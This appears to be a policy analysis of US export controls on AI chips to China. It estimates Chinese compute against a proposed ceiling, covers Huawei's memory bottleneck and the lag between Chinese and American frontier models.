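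Pilz and Khan also estimate that the top five developers in the United States average about 10 times the compute of the top five in China, with an 80% range of 6 to 18. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that range equals 13 to 22 months of growth. Parrack put the ratio between leading laboratories at only 3.5, but that figure isn't directly comparable with a top-five average, because one very well-supplied Chinese laboratory could come close to its American rival while the next four had little.

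Measured by memory bandwidth, US developers have only about 6 times as much compute as Chinese developers. This is partly because of the H20, which has 0.15 times the processing speed of an H100 but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). China's 1.5 million H20s therefore equal 224,000 H100s by processing speed and almost 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Since memory bandwidth often limits inference, the US lead in serving users is probably smaller than the usual ratio, based on processing speed, implies.

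### Could officials tell whether China was above 10%?

At the start of 2026, a 10% ceiling would have been about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Whether China exceeded it depends on which of ChinaTalk's four sources one counts. The ranges below combine ChinaTalk's ranges for each source, again assuming that their errors are unrelated.

| What counts toward the ceiling | Central estimate | 90% range | Above 1.6 million? |
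|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million | 1.0 to 1.6 million | Very probably not |
| Smuggled chips as well | 1.8 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million | Probably |
| Rented chips as well | 2.8 million | 2.2 to 4.0 million | Almost certainly |

If the definition in Moolenaar's 2025 letter excludes smuggled chips, China was below the ceiling and could have bought about 200,000 H200s. If it includes them, there is roughly a three in four chance that China was above the ceiling, which is a weak basis for refusing a year of sales. If rented chips also count, the total is more uncertain, but China was above the ceiling because even a low estimate is well over 1.6 million.

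In the middle case, the uncertainty about China's total compute is large enough to change BIS's decision. The evidence is consistent with China having either 1.3 million or 2.7 million H100-equivalents. At the lower figure, BIS could have approved 300,000 H200s, but at the higher one it would have had to refuse every sale until the US total grew by about 70%.

The US total is uncertain too. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about 72% of the world's compute within its borders, which would be 14.4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's world total. Counting by location therefore lowers the ceiling to 1.44 million. China's legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone would nearly reach it, so officials could not be sure whether China was under the ceiling even without counting smuggled chips.

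Officials could apply a ceiling of 5% or 20% without a good estimate of smuggling. A 5% ceiling would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, which China's legal imports and own chips exceed even at the low end of their range. The chips inside China would almost certainly total less than a 20% ceiling, which would be 3.2 million.

Whether China is above the ceiling can also change within a year. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 17 million H100-equivalents. If American companies kept most of them, the US total would roughly double, and a 10% ceiling would rise from 1.6 million to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. China could be above the ceiling in January and below it in December, even after adding a million H100-equivalents. Officials who used ChinaTalk's count in December would be comparing a current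 US figure with a Chinese figure almost a year old.

ChinaTalk wants the government to make cloud companies identify their Chinese customers, which could replace the estimate of 600,000 to 1.8 million rented H100-equivalents with something close to an actual count. No such rule would work for smuggling, because smugglers hide what they do. US intelligence agencies may have better estimates of smuggling than the public ones, but they would also have to revise them as they learned of new cases. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Under a cap that counted smuggled chips, that one case could have reduced the number of H200s Nvidia could sell to China by 72,000.

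## Whether Chinese chip production would fill the gap

The US government can refuse export licenses, but it can't control what Chinese factories make. By early 2026, those factories had supplied about a third of China's compute, according to ChinaTalk. Huang expects them to supply whatever American companies don't sell.

Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined speed of 880,000 H100s. The January rule could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s, each as fast as an H100. To replace them, Huawei would have to more than triple its output within a year.

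### Equipment, usable chips and memory

Most of Huawei's processors now come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The best machines for printing chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and US and allied export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one through 2030.

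Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole processor. In Epoch's example, if 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work, only 12% of AI processors measuring 800 square millimeters would. By the same formula, about 18% of the 665-square-millimeter processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimeter ones in its newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller ones also fit on each wafer, the silicon disc that factories cut into chips, so a wafer would yield about 3.3 times as many working processors of the smaller size. This probably explains why Huawei's main chip of 2026 is slower than its chip of 2025.

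But processors are not Huawei's main constraint. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processors from TSMC in violation of export controls. They expected SMIC to be able to make enough processors by the end of 2025, when its advanced capacity would be about 45,000 wafers a month, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei could get millions of processors from 20,000 wafers a month or fewer.

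Each finished 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate that market, and the United States restricted their sales to China in December 2024. China had prepared by buying 13 million stacks, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the rule's announcement and the date it took full effect.

A 910C contains two processors, so the number Huawei can finish is:

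*Finished chips = the smaller of (processors ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)*

The 13 million memory stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips. For 2026, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could get enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs, but they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 chips. Doubling SMIC's capacity would therefore not increase the number of finished chips, while another million stacks would add 125,000.

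CXMT already makes large amounts of DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers. To make HBM, it has to stack several DRAM chips and connect them vertically, which takes different tools and a lot of practice. Chinese equipment companies, including Naura, are developing their own machines for assembling the stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Lithography will become a problem later. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* expects CXMT to manage without EUV lithography up to the 1β generation of DRAM, and to find the next generation extremely difficult.

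### Where Huawei found memory in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch's estimate is higher because Huawei found other ways to get memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
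| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Half of the total comes from the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed around memory other than HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for the first part of inference, where memory speed matters less.

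Chips with foreign HBM supply about 40% of the computing power in this estimate, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Huawei will therefore need Chinese HBM in 2027, but the evidence conflicts on how much exists. CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was still testing and would probably miss that date. In September, The Investor, a Korean business site, reported that CXMT was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E, with low yields. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, without saying who made it.

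If Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch forecasts, its output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's instead of 3.8%. The missing memory therefore matters much more for the 2027 forecast than for the 2026 one.

Huawei's prices also point to a shortage. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), and that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) described a report that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand, even as it moved its next training chip forward by three quarters.

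Revenue offers a rough check on the number of chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of 2026, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch's estimate would alone bring in about $12.5 billion. So either Huawei expected to deliver few 950DTs before the end of the year, or large customers pay well below those prices. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

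### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

The main forecasts compare Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's, measured in total computing power.

| Forecast | Huawei chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 0.8 million in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 0.4 million, 1 million, 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
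| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026, 6% at most |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 in 2026 | About 1% or less through 2028 |

McGuire presents the high case as very aggressive, but for 2025 it matches the estimates of both SemiAnalysis and Epoch, so the 5% figure for that year is better read as a central estimate than an upper limit. For 2026, Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases.

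In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and still falls further behind Nvidia. Nvidia's output more than doubles over the same period, from 4.5 million chips to 10.1 million, and its chips get much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power per gigabyte of it. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia's total output is therefore about 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still makes about 100 times as much. More memory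 would help Huawei less at that point because its processors would be so much slower. Huawei's output in 2028 is about 1% of Nvidia's measured by computing power, but 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

This forecast already assumes very fast growth in Chinese memory production. CXMT's wafers for HBM rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and Huawei gets about two-thirds of the HBM made from them. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it bought from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

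The range of estimates is much wider for 2030. In Epoch's optimistic case for China, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, up from about 1 million in 2028. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about Chinese memory. It places Chinese memory one product generation behind the leaders, while The Investor's report puts the gap at three to five years. But *Escape Velocity* agrees that memory is Huawei's bottleneck.

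Comparing Huawei with Nvidia only roughly compares the two countries. Other Chinese companies supply about a fifth of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Google and Amazon also make chips. But even if these differences changed the Huawei-to-Nvidia ratio by a factor of two, Chinese production in 2026 and 2027 would still be far too small to replace what the United States could sell.

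### Whether refusing sales speeds up self-reliance

Huang's argument that refusing sales strengthens Huawei is about the longer run. Chinese companies switch to Huawei when they can't buy from Nvidia. ByteDance bought almost no Ascends in 2025 but planned to spend $5.6 billion on them in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). It did so partly because the US halted H20 sales in April 2025 and partly because use of its AI services was growing fast. The planned purchase is almost half the revenue Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026.

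It is less clear that this demand leads to more chips. Huawei could already sell more than it can make, and more customers don't increase its supply of HBM. Critics cite Chinese designers' share of China's market, which was more than half by mid-2026, but a share can rise without any increase in production. If Huawei and Nvidia were the only sellers and each sold a million chips, Nvidia's exit would raise Huawei's share from 50% to 100% with no change in Huawei's output.

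Beijing also pushed companies toward Chinese chips when American ones were available. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes how China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Washington let H20 sales resume that same month. In early 2026 Beijing approved purchases of 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, less than a fifth of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April. It also considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

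McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 to get permission to buy something better. The timing fits, since Washington approved the H200 a few months later. But Beijing kept restricting purchases after that approval, which suggests bargaining was not its only reason. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked the United States in the 2025 trade talks to relax the limits on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. One would expect this if Beijing wanted to finish its own chips more than it wanted to buy foreign ones.

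US policy is partly responsible for China's caution. Chinese commentators cite the sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 as proof that the United States can withdraw any chip it sells. H200 sales were low early in 2026 partly because the State Department held up licenses for a security review.

China began building its own chip industry well before the first broad chip controls of October 2022. CXMT was founded in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM*, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. But investment grew sharply after the controls. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei's Eric Xu said controls and supply problems had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according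 to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

This is the best evidence that US policy sped up Chinese chipmaking, but it concerns a different policy. Huawei needs factories in China because it can't legally have its AI chips made at TSMC. Selling H200s to Alibaba would not change that. The limits on TSMC, equipment and HBM give Huawei a reason to invest, but they also slow it down, and so far the second effect has been much larger, as the HBM shortage shows.

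Refusing to sell chips to China probably speeds up the development of software for Huawei's chips, because Huawei's customers would have less reason to do this work if they could buy enough chips from Nvidia. When engineers at companies like DeepSeek run large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest, especially since Chinese laboratories often publish their designs. If better software raised the share of peak speed that a training cluster uses from 30% to 40%, Huawei's customers would get a third more useful compute from the same chips.

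### When sales would slow Chinese chipmaking

American chip sales to China could slow Huawei only if they left it with chips it couldn't sell. But in late 2026, Chinese suppliers couldn't meet demand. They were raising prices and choosing which customers to serve first, and one of them, Iluvatar CoreX, diverted chips from its own use to ByteDance.

Beijing would also have to let companies buy enough American chips to displace Chinese ones. A quota on each order would prevent that, and so would China's protected home market, which Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts among the country's main advantages. Buyers would keep ordering from Huawei unless they trusted Washington not to stop sales again.

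Finally, lower sales would have to reduce investment. Beijing is offering its chipmakers as much as $70 billion in subsidies, according to Wang and Delach, and could increase them if Huawei lost revenue. CXMT, whose memory matters most, earns its money mainly from ordinary DRAM, and competition from the H200 would barely affect those sales. It also raised $8.6 billion by selling shares in July 2026.

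These conditions could become easier to meet around 2030, if Chinese companies make enough memory and start competing for customers. If chip output is growing quickly by then, even a short delay would reduce it substantially. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei's output grows almost fourfold a year, to around 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A three-month delay would cut that total by about 4 million, twice what China would gain from buying 2 million H200s. If output only doubled each year after 2028, reaching 4 million in 2030, the same delay would cut it by about 600,000, and the H200 sale would help China more than it hurt.

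The case for selling H200s to China is strongest if Chinese production is about to take off and American sales can delay it. Production could be about to take off, but there is little evidence that sales would delay it, because the growth depends mostly on how well CXMT learns to make HBM. China would also get the H200s years before any reduction in Huawei's output, which matters a great deal to people who think AI will soon be doing most AI research.

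### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 estimates of the compute ratio compare two US policies and count rented chips as part of China's total. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies, and the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 before falling. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals and withdraws the H200 licenses, which raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. The ratio after 2027 then depends on Chinese chip production.

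| US ÷ China in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese production | Strong growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The ratio of US to Chinese compute ranges from 5 to 17 under strict enforcement and from 3 to 5 under the transactional policy, depending on how much China produces. If the United States has 100 units of compute in every case, China has 6 or 20 units under strict enforcement and 20 or 33 under the transactional policy. Strong production adds about 14 units under either policy, and choosing the transactional policy over strict enforcement also adds about 14, so on these figures US policy and Chinese production matter about equally. Production seems to matter far more under strict enforcement in large part because the comparison uses ratios.

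The jump from 6 to 12 in 2027 means enforcement would remove half the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have. That is plausible, because smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of ChinaTalk's total at the start of 2026. But Washington can't take back chips already in China, so it would have to end most foreign rentals within about a year and keep out new smuggled chips.

Rhodium's strong-production case looks more favorable to China than Epoch's optimistic one. To reach 20 units under strict enforcement, China would need domestic chips worth nearly a fifth of everything installed in the United States. In Epoch's case, Huawei reaches 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output only in 2030, after several years at around 1%, and one year of higher output can't make up for the small stock built before it. A 2030 ratio of 5 under strict enforcement is therefore possible, but it would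 require faster progress in memory than most of the evidence suggests.

Moolenaar's 10% ceiling would hold in only one of the four cases, the one that combines strict enforcement with weak Chinese production. With strong production, China would have about 20% even if the United States refused every sale. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep Washington between the two export policies in these cases, while Beijing continues to build its own industry.

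### What the limits cost

The most obvious cost is lost sales. McGuire says that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and Reuters puts the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. The US government also gives up its 25% share of revenue from H200 sales to China.

Nvidia can now sell many of those chips to other buyers. McGuire noted in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. The loss would be larger if demand elsewhere weakened and Nvidia had chips to spare.

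Other companies bear some of the cost. After the November rule on rented chips, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues.

Retaliation could do more damage, because it can hit industries unrelated to AI. In 2025, China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart those shipments. Beijing could do the same in response to a cap, and if BIS recalculated the cap every year, the two governments would have a new reason for dispute each time.

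The last drawback is the loss of influence over Chinese developers, who mostly write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Chinese state media treat this dependence as a danger, which suggests the influence is real. Huawei is far from replacing CUDA. It reported only 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

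But Washington probably couldn't use this influence without losing it. A threat to cut off chips works only if Chinese companies believe it, and companies that believe it have good reason to move their software to Huawei before a cutoff. The H20 halt of April 2025 had that effect on ByteDance.

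## What has happened to the US lead since 2022

China is months behind the United States in AI, though it has only about a tenth of the compute. If total compute decides how far a country gets, the gap should be much larger. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that up to December 2025 Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

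### Turning test scores into months

To measure the lag, researchers first have to put all models on one scale, even though the benchmarks change every year. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, borrow a method from school exams. They assign each model an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the results. In the version CAISI (2026) uses:

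*Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so the lag is given as a range. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, scores 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5, scores 158.6. American developers passed K3's level between those two dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before K3's release. The blogger scaling01 (2026) got the same range from a preliminary score in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The table applies this method to Epoch's scores as of September 2026.

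| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 14 or more |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.5 to 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6 to 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 to 5 |

R1 almost caught up with US models in January 2025. Chinese models then fell about seven months behind, until K3 narrowed the gap again. Some of the movement since late 2025 could be noise, because K3's score has a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. That range alone is consistent with a lag of roughly three to eight months.

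By late November 2026, some observers expected China's lag to grow. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, the top of the range Wang gave that month.

### How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

The same model can look two months behind on one set of tests and eight or more on another. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a widely quoted index. The lags on it below come from scaling01 for K3 and, for the two DeepSeek models, from yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

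| Model | Months behind, Artificial Analysis | Months behind, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 | 3.5 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | 8.6 to 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

China's lag behind the US has shrunk sharply on Artificial Analysis's index, but on Epoch's, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind in April 2026 than V3 had been in December 2024. According to scaling01, tests of AI agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

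CAISI also tested V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind American models, using benchmarks it chose before seeing any results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. It solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics exam, compared with 92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

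*How far behind are open models?* found a similar gap across 17 benchmarks. Open models, which anyone can download and which include most leading Chinese models, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

K3's release prompted the most confident claims that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Fedasiuk, who supports chip controls, wrote that the gap was down to weeks. Moonshot's own results were more modest, with K3 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that the 35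 included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics.

K3 was clearly weak at cybersecurity. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, gave models 41 flaws in the Chrome browser to exploit. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. Later versions may be harder to judge, because Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of the upgraded Kimi it launched in October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

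*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first reliable agent. However, the leading American companies also began releasing models every 51 days instead of every 120, so the open models went from about two releases behind to about three.

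### Models that laboratories have not released

All of these lags are measured between public releases, but American laboratories often have better models in private. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it in April. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February.

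If Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, a delay of 114 days would raise the lag from 4.4–5.3 months to about 8–9 months. This is an upper estimate because Moonshot must also have spent some time on testing. OpenAI had an even longer delay earlier with GPT-4, which it released 218 days after finishing training, so the same correction would add even more to the lag in 2023 and 2024.

Catching up may also take longer than the lag suggests. The blogger scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will reach Mythos's level around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement (range about 9 to 14 months). Epoch AI finds that the best open models since January 2026 have been four months behind on average, but 8 points lower. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

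### A tenfold compute gap and a lag of months

Most estimates put US compute at 6 to 12 times China's. At a ratio of 10, the growth rates used earlier imply a lag of 17 months if Chinese laboratories get no help from American advances, and 8 months if they get every new algorithm immediately. Epoch's average lag of 7 months is close to the second figure. K3's lag is shorter, and closer to the 4 months implied by Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading laboratories. These lags are consistent with compute mattering, but only if Chinese developers learn from American ones very quickly.

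Estimates of training compute show how much of China's progress in 2025 did not come from larger training runs. The figures below are from Epoch AI, and most of those for American models are rough.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.7 |
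| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146.1 |

Between V3 and K2 Thinking, the best Chinese score rose 13 points in just over ten months, about as fast as the American frontier, while training compute rose by only a quarter. K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. This is strong evidence against the idea that the size of the final training run determines the result. It is weaker evidence about total compute, because the figures leave out experiments, failed runs and the compute used to serve users.

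### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

V3 became famous for being cheap. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 Nvidia H800s. V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with a sixth of the training compute, but it came out 21 months later. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold a year, they would have cut it about 24-fold in that time, so V3's low cost was well within the normal rate of progress.

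R1 followed 25 days later. It started from V3 and added reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering. This took about 18% more total compute than V3 and raised the score by 6.6 points. OpenAI had released the first such model four months earlier but hid its reasoning from users, so DeepSeek knew that the approach worked but had to find out how.

The first controls limited the speed of the links between chips but not the speed of the chips themselves, so the H800 was legal to sell to China until late 2023. V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that those controls did little, but poor evidence about the later ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

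DeepSeek then fell behind, taking 16 months after V3 to release V4. A shortage of Nvidia chips could explain the delay, as could DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

K3 was much larger than earlier Chinese models, with 2.8 trillion parameters against about 1 trillion for K2. Epoch's estimates of training compute stop at the end of 2025, so any figure for K3 is a guess. If Moonshot increased both the parameters used per token and the amount of training text 2.8-fold, K3 took about eight times as much compute as K2 Thinking, or 33 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about three months at 40% of their peak speed. That many H100s would be less than half a percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

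DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes Kimi K3 to months of work on architecture and training methods, which Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, described at an Nvidia conference in March. But Yu's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (2026) reports allegations that Moonshot copied capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

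The most specific hardware claim involves a small number of chips. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, or about 640 H100-equivalents. Training a model of K3's estimated size on them would take around four years. If Moonshot did train K3 on restricted chips, it had far more than 256 of them.

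### How Chinese laboratories have stayed close

Published research and open models help laboratories catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how to reproduce it. DeepSeek's R1 fits that description, and DeepSeek in turn published its method. This explains a short lag but couldn't explain a Chinese lead, which hasn't appeared on Epoch's index so far.

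Distillation goes further than copying an idea, because the follower also copies the stronger model's behavior. The follower can train its own model on the stronger model's answers and have the stronger model grade its model's work. This saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already run the experiments behind those answers. But the follower can copy only what appears in the stronger model's outputs.

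scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, and The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. K3's test results fit the accusation. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block help with hacking, so distilling them would transfer little hacking skill, and K3 was weak at hacking. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 for such tasks.

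Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI after access got harder. The company planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests distillation had been saving Z.AI a significant amount of work. One delayed model is not enough to show how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

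China has kept up without any national effort to pool chips, and concentrating chips on a few runs explains less of its progress than one might expect. When AI Futures Project compared laboratories, DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese one, had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, against 5% to 10% for OpenAI.

Smuggled and rented chips supply about half of China's compute. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for a model significantly larger than K3. Moonshot's developers evidently think restricted chips are worth the trouble of getting. The chips Chinese companies bought before the limits tightened mattered most for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and they matter less each year as models grow.

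### Signs of shortage

Shortages have been easiest to see when a Chinese model becomes popular. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company said (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers for almost three weeks because it was short of servers.

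Sudden demand can overwhelm any company, and OpenAI also paused new ChatGPT subscriptions for a time in 2023, so reports from inside Chinese laboratories are stronger evidence of a compute shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after ten days of visits, concluded that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot looking for chips to rent as far away as Europe.

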